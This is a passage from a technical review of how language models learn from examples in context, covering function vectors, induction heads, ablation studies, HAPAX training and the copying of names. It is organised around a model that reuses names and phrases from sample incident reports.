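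The proposal predicts failure on tasks that run in both directions, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and uppercase letters to lowercase. Such a task needs $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. If $W$ has rank one, $x$ and $y$ are multiples of the same vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $x = Wy = cWx = cy = c^2x$, so $c$ must be 1 or −1. The only two-way tasks the matrix can do are therefore copying its input and reversing its sign.

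The researchers tested this on Llama-7B, a full-sized language model:

| Task | Accuracy with ten examples | Accuracy with the task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower to upper case | 100% | 91% |
| Upper to lower case | 100% | 99% |
| Whichever case is opposite | 100% | 55% |
| Singular to plural | 88% | 78% |
| Plural to singular | 94% | 89% |
| Whichever number is opposite | 76% | 51% |

With the vector, the model often gave the right letter in the wrong case. Copying and antonyms, the two exceptions that the theory allows, also did well, reaching 98% and 73%. The researchers treat antonyms as an instance of reversed sign.

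The theory fits these results better than it fits the rest of the table. Taken literally, it also rules out mapping 26 letters to 26 different capitals with a rank-one matrix, yet the vector reached 91% on that task. The nonlinear layers of a real model clearly do more than the simplified model allows. The failure on two-way tasks is therefore an observed limit of one vector in one model, and the proof applies only to the simplified case. The limit still matters because the same model solved the case-switching task perfectly when the examples were in its prompt, so the full prompt contained something useful that the vector did not.

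Dong and colleagues inserted a different task vector at every arrow in a few-shot prompt. On two-way tasks, this did only 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points better than inserting a single vector in the same prompt.

### Instructions and examples

A user could also describe the incident report in words, asking for three labelled parts and a remedy at the end. If a model formed the same internal representation of a task from samples as from instructions, the two would be interchangeable. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". In place of shuffled answers, they used text unrelated to the task, matched to the instructions in length and in the probability the model assigned to it.

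The instruction vectors raised accuracy without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But they came mostly from different heads than the vectors built from examples. Of the top 20 heads for each kind of prompt, the two kinds had only 7 in common in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 4 in an 8-billion-parameter one. The instruction heads also had lower causal scores, which suggests that more heads contribute when a model processes an instruction.

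Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone, which could mean that they carry different information. But adding the same vector twice did about as well in some cases, so part of the gain may come from a stronger intervention. The difference in heads is better evidence that samples and instructions engage partly separate mechanisms. The comparison also slightly favours instructions, because the researchers dropped some tasks in which examples make the expected answer format clear but a short instruction may not.

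### Longer outputs

Most of the evidence on function vectors and task vectors comes from tasks with answers of a word or two. Hendel and colleagues used only single-token answers, and the other studies relied mainly on the same kinds of task. The incident reports also differ from these prompts because they are finished outputs with no inputs. There are no input–answer pairs to shuffle, and researchers would have to decide what counts as a report's "input" before applying the standard extraction.

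A vector could govern a longer text in several ways. Its effect at the first token could last to the end, the model could rebuild the same representation at every token, or the model could form a new one for each part of the text. The early experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. Todd and colleagues let GPT-J write several tokens of ordinary text, and with the English–French vector it completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours" ("every day"). Sometimes it went on to translate the whole sentence. But they added the vector again at each new token, so the results do not show how long the effect of one insertion lasts.

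Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, inserted a task vector once, at the colon before the answer, and tested answers with several parts. They used versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some tasks repeated one operation, such as giving the antonyms of three words. Others worked on a whole list, for example by reversing it, and a third kind applied a different operation to each word. The researchers scored each part separately. To trace accuracy from part to part, they used only prompts that the model answered perfectly with eight examples, so a decline could not simply mean that the model was unable to do the later parts.

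The effect of the restored task often faded as the answer went on, even though later tokens could still attend to the altered colon. In some repeated and list tasks, the single insertion was enough for the model to do the task through the end of the answer, but in the mixed tasks it was enough for only the first part.

In the mixed tasks, the representation of each later part formed at the comma just before it. Inserting activity at the commas alone did not fully restore the later parts, so the researchers suggest that the colon and the commas each hold some of what is needed. In ordinary few-shot prompts, activity from the colon before an answer could restore a task in a new prompt, while activity from most other formatting tokens restored almost nothing. Yet a probe could identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing from nearly any of those tokens. They contained information about the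 task, but usually in a form that did not make the model perform it when moved to a new prompt.

Transfer worked poorly on two of the 14 simple tasks, both of which required the model to count how many of three words were colours or fruits. Even with 32 examples, the vector recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples gave, although the answer was a single number. Activity at a single token may not be able to represent tasks that require the model to keep track of something.

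These results make it seem unlikely that the model uses a single representation for the entire mail report. Each label ends in a colon, where the model could instead form a representation of the part that follows. After "Next step:", this representation would only need to encode something like "a repair for the fault just named", with "a faulty update" as its input, much as an antonym vector takes "big" as its input. That would explain how the model can write "install the patch". A researcher could test this by recording activity at that colon in prompts with varied samples, inserting it into a report with no samples, and checking whether the model then writes a suitable repair.

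The experiments of Li and colleagues leave room for other explanations. They moved activity from one token at one layer, so they would miss a representation spread over many tokens or layers, and overwriting the stream may destroy information that the model needs later. A check with function vectors, which are added to the stream instead of overwriting it, gave consistent results. Even the longer answers in the experiments were short lists of words, and the researchers warn that the pattern may not hold in natural prose, where the parts of a task often have no clear boundaries.

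## What happens when either mechanism is removed

Adding a function vector to a prompt shows what the vector can do, but not whether the model needs it. Researchers test whether a model needs function vectors or induction heads to learn from examples by removing one of them and measuring how the model's performance changes. Most studies disable heads in a model that has already been trained. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues instead trained a new model in a way that did little to reward copying.

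### Why induction heads looked essential

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, gave Llama-3-8B prompts that label four-letter sequences "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters are random. With ten examples, the model labelled 91.3% of new sequences correctly. Ablating the 1% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, about ten of 1,024, cut this to 59.7% (guessing would give 50%). Ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers cut it only to 85.9%.

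Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would need, such as attention to the labels after earlier colons. Accuracy fell to 65.3%, almost as far as when the heads were removed. They concluded that the heads work by matching and copying. But FV heads also attend mainly to the answers in the examples, so the same block would probably disable them too. The experiment shows that the heads need to attend to the labels, but not how they use them.

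The effect also appeared in ordinary classification. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether a sentence was subjective, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of the accuracy it had gained from ten examples, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%.

### Separating the two kinds of head

Yin and Steinhardt asked whether results like these came from copying or from FV heads that happen to score well on induction. They scored every head in 12 models on both induction and FV, and took the top 2% on each. In seven models the two groups shared no heads, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical FV head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked about as high on the FV score.

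This correlation matters when a researcher ablates more than a few heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, a typical FV head would rank between 51st and 102nd on induction, so removing the top 10% by induction score (102 heads) would also remove many of the FV heads.

Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by ablating "with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by FV score, and when they removed FV heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used any of these tasks to choose the FV heads.

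Without exclusion, removing FV heads did the most damage, followed by removing induction heads and then random heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above a billion parameters hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, but removing FV heads still hurt it badly. Most of the damage from removing induction heads without exclusion therefore seems to come from heads that score highly on both measures.

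The two ablations did similar damage in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters, and the gap between them widened as models grew. The trend is less certain at the small end because the smallest model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. The reason for the trend is unclear, because FV scores did not rise steadily with size.

The FV heads excluded from the ablation still have high induction scores, so the model may keep copying with them after losing its other induction heads. The experiment therefore shows that a larger model can do these tasks without the induction heads that contribute little to function vectors, but not that it can do them without copying.

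Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, used the same procedure on three models with the same depth as a 3-billion-parameter model. One was ordinary, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating them during training, and one ran a block of layers twice. In all three, FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance. But when the researchers removed larger shares of heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. How much a model relies on copying therefore seems to depend on how it was built as well as on its size.

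### Why two measures gave opposite verdicts

Yin and Steinhardt also measured what they call token-loss difference, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which Olsson and colleagues had used to score in-context learning. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads hurt this measure more than removing FV heads did, whereas removing FV heads hurt few-shot accuracy more. The gap in token-loss difference narrowed in larger models. Kapl and colleagues found the same reversal between the two measures in all three of their models.

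Token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy measure different skills. A model can improve its token-loss difference by copying names and phrases that appeared before the 500th token. Suppose, with invented numbers, that copying raises the probability of one token in ten from 0.05 to 0.9. The loss on each of those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.1, so the average loss falls by 0.29, which is roughly the size of the jump that Olsson and colleagues took as the arrival of in-context learning. Copying doesn't help with a few-shot task such as naming the capital of Egypt, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

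Kapl and colleagues measured the damage at each token position after removing 9% of heads. The loss from removing FV heads soon levelled off, while the loss from removing induction heads kept growing through the text, as one would expect if later positions have more preceding text to copy from.

This difference can explain why Olsson and colleagues attributed so much to induction heads, but it cannot explain Crosbie and Shutova's result, because they measured accuracy directly. Yin and Steinhardt point to the overlap between induction heads and FV heads to explain that result. This is plausible for the larger ablations but less convincing for the smallest, which removed ten heads from Llama-3-8B. If the overlap in that model were like that in Yin and Steinhardt's models, only one or two of the ten would be among the top FV heads, yet removing all ten lowered accuracy by 31.6 percentage points.

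The type of task probably explains part of this. In the letter task, the right answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words already appear several times in the prompt, so copying works well once a head has found a similar example. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an even larger effect on artificial token sequences that the models could only learn from the prompt. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance.

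Even pure repetition does not always depend on the top few induction heads. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), ablating each model's five strongest induction heads removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of its gain on repeated blocks of random tokens.

### Heads that change function during training

Induction heads might still matter as a stage in training, even if finished models can do without most of them. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through eight checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time the induction heads appeared, and then kept rising.

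Early in training, many heads that became FV heads had induction scores as high as those of the dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their FV scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from an FV head to an induction head.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures about why some induction heads become function vector (FV) heads during training. The first is that induction is a simpler early version of the FV mechanism, which replaces it once it works better. This doesn't explain the FV heads whose induction scores were low throughout. The second is that FV heads combine induction with something else, and their induction scores fall because their attention is divided among several jobs. If so, heads with high FV scores and low induction scores should matter less, yet removing them seriously hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first conjecture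 but call it speculative. The order in which the heads change cannot show that FV heads needed the induction stage. Testing that requires training a model in which the stage is missing or much weaker.

### Training a model with little incentive to copy

Şahin and colleagues did this with a training method called HAPAX, after the term *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. In ordinary training, every token the model predicts counts towards its loss. HAPAX leaves a token out of the loss if it and the token before it have appeared together earlier in the same stretch of text. The model still reads these tokens, but it isn't trained to predict them.

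If the two incident reports appeared one after the other in training, HAPAX would leave out of the loss the tokens in the second report that strict copying could supply: "Dana", "Whitlock", "Cause", "Next" and "step". Each of these follows the same token as in the first report.

The rule removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers trained an ordinary model on the same text and tested both on random repetition, in which the model reads 25 random tokens, then the first 24 again, and must supply the last. At the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether the lost training signal caused the drop, they trained another model that ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, this model scored 93.5%, against 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

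The next test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples each, including capitals, past tenses, translation and three tasks on whole sentences or passages. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right answer often appears among the examples even though the task is meant to be abstractive. The researchers therefore ran each task again with examples that never contained the right answer. They later repeated the comparison with models of 2.8 billion parameters:

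| Accuracy | Ordinary, 1B | HAPAX, 1B | Ordinary, 2.8B | HAPAX, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| All 34 tasks, right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 18.4% | 30.3% |
| Three sentence-level tasks | 39.2% | 9.4% | 41.2% | 23.2% |
| Three sentence-level tasks, right answer kept out | 4.7% | 18.1% | 12.7% | 55.6% |

In the normal test, the two 1-billion-parameter models score almost the same, so a model can learn abstractive tasks about as well with far less copying. Keeping the right answer out of the examples lowers the ordinary model's score by 5.5 points, which suggests that a good part of its score came from reusing labels. With four equally common answers and five examples, the right answer appears in the prompt 76% of the time, and picking one of the prompt's labels at random would score 25%. On a task that asks which of four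 instruments a person plays, the ordinary model scored 23.9% in the normal test and 0.0% when the right answer was missing from the examples.

In the second test, if the right answer is "positive", all five examples are labelled "negative", because sentiment has only two labels. A model that copies labels will therefore nearly always be wrong. The ordinary model's score fell from 64.6% to 2.7%.

Leaving the right answer out of the examples also favours a model that avoids repeating tokens from the prompt, and the HAPAX models seem to do this. Six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the 1-billion-parameter HAPAX model lowered the probability of the token they should have copied, compared with two in the ordinary model. On sentiment, the 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 28.8% in the normal test, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels,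 and 86.7% when the right answer was missing from the examples. Some of that 86.7% probably comes from avoiding the label in the prompt. The HAPAX model's lead of 22.1% to 15.1% is therefore good evidence that the ordinary model copies labels, but it exaggerates how much better the HAPAX model is at abstraction.

Tasks with many possible answers give a cleaner comparison, because keeping the right answer out of the examples hardly changes the scores. On past tenses, the smaller HAPAX model scored 78.2% and the ordinary model 55.3%. Both were close to failing at translation, where the HAPAX model averaged 6.1% over eight tasks and the ordinary model 4.3%.

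Losing copying did hurt performance on extractive tasks. The ordinary model picked out the first of three items correctly 94.9% of the time, compared with 19.1% for the HAPAX model. The ordinary model found the person named in a sentence 72.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for the HAPAX model.

During training, token-loss difference rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as Olsson and colleagues had found, but got worse in the HAPAX model. When the researchers calculated the difference only at positions that copying could not predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden rise, and the two models did not differ significantly. This is strong evidence that token-loss difference mostly measures copying.

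FV heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and ablating them hurt its abstractive accuracy. This counts against the idea that FV heads need a strong induction stage first. They may still need a weak one, since one HAPAX head reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 of 128 heads in the ordinary model. A stricter version of HAPAX, which also ignored near-matches such as the same word with and without a leading space, suppressed copying further. However, it excluded 52.5% of tokens, and accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9%. That drop is hard to interpret because so much of the training signal was gone.

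The main result comes from one training run per method. Two further runs with different random seeds showed the same patterns, but they used different hardware and a different number format. The 2.8-billion-parameter comparison also comes from a single run, and the model trained with randomly ignored tokens was trained for 5,000 of 19,900 steps. The largest models in the two main studies have about 7 billion parameters, and none was trained to follow instructions, unlike the assistants people would ask to write an incident report.

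### From short answers to incident reports

All these studies score short answers, and the scoring often ignores features that matter in a sample output. Crosbie and Shutova checked only which of the permitted labels had the highest probability, so a model that was no longer able to reproduce the prompt's layout could still score 100%. In their translation tasks, Şahin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it began with the right word, whatever came after.

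The evidence is most relevant to names. A model has to copy "Omar Reyes" from the employee's notes, and the HAPAX model was much worse at finding a person's name in a sentence. The same ability could make a model copy "Dana Whitlock" from an example by mistake, but no test counted such errors. Removing induction heads might make both names less likely without changing their ratio, and the model would then make the same mistake about as often.

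Copying ought to help a model reproduce the three labels because they are repeated strings, but the studies support this only as a guess. The HAPAX model would be a good test because its training did not reward repeating such strings. If it still wrote "Summary", "Cause" and "Next step" after reading two reports, strong copying would not be necessary for the layout. Accuracy on Yin and Steinhardt's 19 tasks cannot settle this, because a wrong layout and a wrong answer both lower it.

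The remedy is closest to an abstractive task. A model that has lost most of its copying ability can still learn such tasks, and FV heads are important for them, so "install the patch" probably depends more on FV heads than on induction heads. This evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from tasks like naming a country's capital, where the answer depends only on the country in the question, while the remedy depends on a cause that the model has just written.

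None of the studies tested tone, length or style of reasoning after removing either mechanism. Kapl and colleagues gave their models worked solutions to school arithmetic problems, but only with all heads intact.

A direct test would ablate each kind of head, with exclusion, while a model writes the whole mail report, and score the name, labels, remedy, word count and tone separately. It would also need to run the prompt without the two sample reports. Kapl and colleagues found that removing FV heads made models worse at predicting ordinary web text, even near the beginning, where there was little context to learn from. So if the mail report came out longer or chattier after such an ablation, the cause could be general damage to the model's writing.

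## Reuse of exact names and phrases

Token-level copying should work best on names. "Dana Whitlock" is a fixed string that follows "Summary:" in both incident reports, and an attention head can copy it without any information about who she is. A model could also copy a representation of the person and generate her name from it. Experiments can distinguish these two kinds of copying because a model makes different mistakes depending on which one it loses.

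### Copying tokens and copying words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched for heads that copy a word as a unit. One of their examples is "waxwing", which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". When the model should write "waxwing" again, a token-level head only needs to promote "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later.

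To find such heads, the researchers wrote prompts in which random tokens lead up to a term like "waxwing", and the same random tokens then appear again, followed by "w". In a corrupted version they replaced the first half with other random tokens, which left nothing to copy. They took one head's output from the intact prompt, at the last random token before "w", and inserted it into the corrupted prompt. The head's concept copying score is the average gain in the probability of the term's second token, $c_2$:

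$$\text{Concept}(H) = \operatorname{mean}_{c}\left[P(c_2 \mid \text{patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

The token copying score uses random tokens in place of the term and measures the token that comes immediately next, $r_1$:

$$\text{Token}(H) = \operatorname{mean}_{r}\left[P(r_1 \mid \text{patched}) - P(r_1 \mid \text{corrupted})\right]$$

The researchers gave every head in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B two scores. The scores were uncorrelated in Llama-3-8B and negatively correlated in the other three models, so a head that did well on one rarely did well on the other. Individual heads had tiny effects. In Llama-2-7B, the best concept head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times as much as the runner-up. The case for a separate kind of head therefore depends mostly on where these heads attend and what happens when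 many of them are removed together.

When the model is about to repeat "windowpane", which splits into "window", "p" and "ane", token induction heads attend to "window", while concept induction heads attend to "ane". Attending to the last token fits earlier findings that models tend to gather a word's meaning there. However, one of the top three token heads in Llama-2-7B also attended to "ane".

Feucht and colleagues then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind. Each prompt listed ten words, followed by the first nine items of a second list that repeated, translated or capitalised those words, or gave their synonyms or antonyms. The researchers checked the first token of the tenth item.

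| Heads ablated | Copying random tokens | Copying English words | Translation, synonyms, antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token induction heads | Fails | Little change | Little change, except in Pythia |
| Concept induction heads | Little change, except in OLMo | Little change | Large drop |

Each ablation spares the tasks that the other damages, a pattern called a double dissociation. A single ablation would be weaker evidence for separate routes, because it might only show that some tasks are harder than others. The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the remaining route. The idea of two routes comes from research on reading, where one patient with a brain injury read the word "canary" aloud as "parrot" because he had access to its meaning but not its letters.

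The separation was much less clear in Pythia, where removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. The researchers say they have no good explanation, but suggest that the two mechanisms may not have fully separated, because Pythia trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. Pythia also differs from the other models in other ways, so this comparison can't establish that the amount of training is the cause. In Llama-2-7B the separation was also weaker for single-token words, which include many first names.

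### What remains when exact copying fails

The researchers also let the models write freely with their top 32 token induction heads ablated. Llama-2-7B had read a literary sentence twice and was supposed to repeat it. It kept "fiery orb" and "opalescent light" but dropped "not without pleasure" and reordered the clauses. Llama-3-8B was supposed to copy a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, but it wrote an equivalent one-line list comprehension.

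Of the four models, only Llama-3-8B wrote code equivalent to the original. Llama-2-7B also turned the loop into a list comprehension, but its version did something different. In the literary sentence, the narrator rereads his own comments on a poet's lines. OLMo had him reread the lines instead, and Pythia kept the opening but then invented a claim that he agreed with the comments. Pythia copied more closely when the researchers ablated 16 heads instead of 32 and gave it more of the sentence to start from.

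These outputs are causal evidence because only the ablation changed, but they are a handful of examples with no overall score. The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because that number produced paraphrase without stopping the copying altogether. Copying did stop in one case, when OLMo and Pythia had to repeat a whole vocabulary list and reproduced none of the words. The high scores for copying English words come from an easier test, in which the model's context contained nine correct items.

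For the mail report, these results suggest that removing token-level copying could change the wording of a mistake without correcting it. Instead of "rotate the keys by Friday", the model might write "replace the keys before the weekend", which is no better at fixing a faulty update.

The model may also use different heads to identify Dana Whitlock and to determine what to do with her name. Feucht and colleagues took the output of 80 concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt about "child" and inserted it into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word. Llama-2-7B then wrote "child" in Chinese. When they instead moved the output of FV heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one, the model kept the word but switched the output language to English. If the same applies here, FV heads would supply something like "name the person who fixed the fault", while concept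 or token heads would supply the person. The two groups are not fully distinct, because in each Llama model the same head had the top score for both roles. The FV result also did not hold for every pair of languages.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025), a follow-up, found a similar division in what the heads read from the residual stream. Word-vector arithmetic for capitals and family words worked best in the part that concept heads read, while arithmetic for spelling changes, such as "code" to "coding", worked best in the part that token heads read.

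### Copying a name to answer a question

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, studied a more ordinary kind of copying, in which the model answers a question with a name from the prompt. They used the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and put 100 names, nearly all of famous people, into five templates. Half the names were one token long and half were two. In one of the resulting prompts, the visitor signs the register with the name Einstein, and the model has to give the name the visitor wrote. The prompt ends with "Answer:".

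Strict induction cannot find the name in four of the five templates, because the name does not directly follow an earlier colon. The model has to locate it by its role in the prompt, as it would have to find "Omar Reyes" in the employee's notes. Strict induction can find "Dana Whitlock" because that name follows the same label that the model has just written.

In one experiment, the researchers let the final token read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model never produced the name with windows in the first half of its layers. It often did with windows around layer 20, did much worse with windows around layer 24, and improved again with windows near the end. In the reverse experiment, blocking attention to the name inside an 8-layer window did the most damage just past the halfway point and at the end. Two separate groups of late layers therefore seem to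 be mainly responsible for copying the name. However, the window experiment used only one-token names, and the researchers excluded one template and any name the model already got wrong under the method's required restrictions.

In another experiment, they let the final token attend to the name but stopped the surrounding tokens from doing so. The model then gave a different name for the same person almost half the time, writing "George" for "Orwell" and "J. R. R. Tolkien" for "Tolkien". This agrees with the paraphrases that Feucht and colleagues found in a different model with a different intervention. Recovering a person and recovering the exact tokens of the name appear to be partly separate processes.

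The surrounding tokens seem to guide later attention and mostly did not store the name. When the final token could attend to them but not to the name, nearly all the model's answers were wrong. In two of the templates, blocking the surrounding tokens from attending to the name also reduced the final token's attention to it, and the model made cruder errors, such as answering "Mouse" when the name was "Nobel". When the final token's normal attention to the name was restored, the model named the right person again in almost all cases. Letting the surrounding tokens attend to the name in layers 5 and 6 alone also made exact copying much more common.

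Fame probably matters a great deal. The model can write "George" for "Orwell" only because it learned in training that both names refer to the same man, but it has no other name for Dana Whitlock. If the same intervention disrupted exact copying of her name, the model might write half of it, describe her as "the engineer", or name someone else. Nobody has tested this with invented people, who are more like the colleagues in a company's incident reports than famous authors are.

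### Choosing between two names

Copying "Omar" rather than "Dana" also requires choosing between names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues first analysed this choice in detail in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), using GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", but strict induction would suggest "the", which followed "to" earlier in the sentence.

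"Interpretability in the Wild" identifies 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use this signal to turn attention away from that name. Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it. Induction heads mainly signal the repetition here. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the test sentences.

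A rule that avoids repeated names would help with the mail report, where "Dana" appears in both samples and "Omar" only in the notes. An induction head would favor the repeated name, because each repetition strengthens its match. The GPT-2 circuit has been shown only in short sentences built on fixed templates, so it may not operate across whole reports.

Later studies have extended and qualified the finding. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested the same task on three sizes of GPT-2 and on LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. In every model, reversing a small part of the internal activity switched the answer to the other name. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compared GPT-2 small with five versions trained from different random starting points. By its test, two or three heads were sufficient in the retrained versions and four in the original, so the size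 of the circuit depends on the training run and on what counts as sufficient.

Token-level heads may also use context to choose which earlier match to copy from. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) found that how much induction heads in Llama-2-7B attend to a repeated name depends on the surrounding sentence. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), copying heads were sometimes right when a match on the preceding tokens pointed to a different place. They usually copied from a place that had no preceding token in common with the current one. This use of context could favour "Omar", since the notes are about the mail relay and the samples are about other faults.

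### Heads that suppress copying

Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that lowered the probability of the right name. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines one of them on ordinary web text. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared, this head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers that token's score. For example, after "All's fair in love and", it lowers the score of a second "love", which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

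Copy suppression complicates ablation experiments because a suppressing head suppresses less once the copying heads are removed. In the earlier invented example, the notes put "Omar" 2 logits ahead and an induction head adds 3 to "Dana". A suppressing head might subtract 1.5 from "Dana" in response.

| Heads at work | "Omar" minus "Dana" | Probability of "Omar" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.0 | 88% |
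| Induction head only | −1.0 | 27% |
| Induction and suppressing heads | 0.5 | 62% |

Ablating the induction head in the intact model raises the difference from 0.5 to 2.0, so the head seems to contribute 1.5 logits when it really contributes 3. This is one form of self-repair, in which other parts of a model seem to compensate for an ablated one. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three main name movers and attributed 39% of the self-repair to the two suppressing heads. Some of the rest came from backup heads, which copy the right name when the main name movers are ablated.

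Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of this compensation is present before anyone ablates anything. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of an upstream signal, from 1 in the normal model to 0 when the signal is gone, and found that the contribution of a later component usually follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the component always opposes the signal. In the invented example, $\gamma$ is −1.5 and "own" is zero, so halving the induction head's output would halve the suppression to 0.75 logits. Seven of the ten testable heads in the GPT-2 small circuit fit such a line, all with a negative $\gamma$. The heads that copy "Dana" could therefore matter more than a simple ablation suggests.

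### Copying that nobody asked for

Copying was the right response in nearly all of these experiments. He et al. told the model to respond with only the name, and Feucht et al. gave it a list or sentence that it was plainly meant to repeat. When a model credits Dana Whitlock with fixing the mail relay, copying conflicts with the notes. The experiments show that certain heads are needed to copy correctly, but not that those heads make a model copy when it should follow the notes.

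Sadani and Kumar (2026), in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, describe a clear case of unwanted copying. They showed a 1.7-billion-parameter model three fixed pairs of real and fake values, then used it to replace private details in documents with invented ones. The model replaced a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name with "Alice Johnson", the fake name from one of the examples, and a Chinese address with "123 Main Street, Boston MA 02101", also from an example.

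Each input then came with three examples from a pool in the same language, so the examples varied between inputs. The German name became "Anna Becker" and the Chinese one became "Li Wei". All 482 calls passed the automatic checks, which rejected only answers that were empty, all punctuation or identical to the input. "Li Wei" was in the pool of Chinese examples, and the paper acknowledges that the model still copied from these pools. Varying the examples spread the copying over more names and made it harder to spot.

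The researchers attribute the reuse to the prompt rather than to the heavy compression of the model's weights, because a version compressed differently gave identical answers to five problem prompts. They did not test an uncompressed model, so compression could still have contributed. The prompt's layout suits an induction head, since "Fake:" comes before "Alice Johnson" in the example and again before the new answer, but the evidence is purely behavioural because nobody examined the model's internals.

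### Three kinds of reuse

When part of an answer resembles the samples, the model may have copied a phrase exactly, such as "Dana Whitlock". It may have referred to the same person or idea in other words, such as "the engineer who restored billing". Or it may have used a stock phrase that it would have written without the samples, such as "by Friday", which appears in one of the reports but is also a common deadline.

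A name that appears in both a sample and a model's imitation may be one the model often uses anyway. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that current models, given little direction, write stories with a narrow set of names, places and jobs, including a lighthouse keeper called Elias. If a user's sample story had a hero called Elias and the model's new story did too, the match would be weak evidence of copying. Large collections of model output can help estimate how often models use a name by default. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), for instance, extracted 57,878 proper names from 44,782 stories by 20 models.

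The simplest test is to change the phrase in the samples and see whether the output changes with it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the mail report ends "by Friday" in 40% of runs when the sample does, in 26% when the sample says "Wednesday" instead, and in 25% when there are no samples. Copying would then account for 14 or 15 of the 40 percentage points, and the model's default tendency to write "by Friday" would account for the rest.

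Comparing outputs with and without samples can't by itself show that the model copied a phrase from the samples. In jokes collected by Holtzman and West, Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of 15 secret words. For the other four it told a joke about a library, which it also told in all 15 runs without a secret. A comparison with those runs alone would suggest that the secret words had produced the atoms joke. Comparing the secret words with one another shows that the joke did not depend on which word the model had, although having a secret at all seems to have changed which stock joke it chose. Sample outputs could likewise prompt a stock phrase that none of them contains.

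Exact reuse is easy to count, but reuse in other words needs a judge. Holtzman and West had a second model pick which of two stories went with a given word, and the same design would work here. One report would come from samples about Dana Whitlock and the billing queue, the other from samples about a different person and fault, and the judge would match each report to its samples. Ablation could then test the mechanism. If the results of Feucht and colleagues carry over, the three kinds of reuse should respond differently:

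| Reuse | Change the samples | Ablate token heads | Ablate concept heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ("Dana Whitlock") | Follows the new name | Falls, or becomes a paraphrase | Little change |
| In other words ("the engineer who restored billing") | Follows the new person | Little change | Falls |
| Stock phrase ("by Friday", as a habit) | Stays | Stays | Stays |

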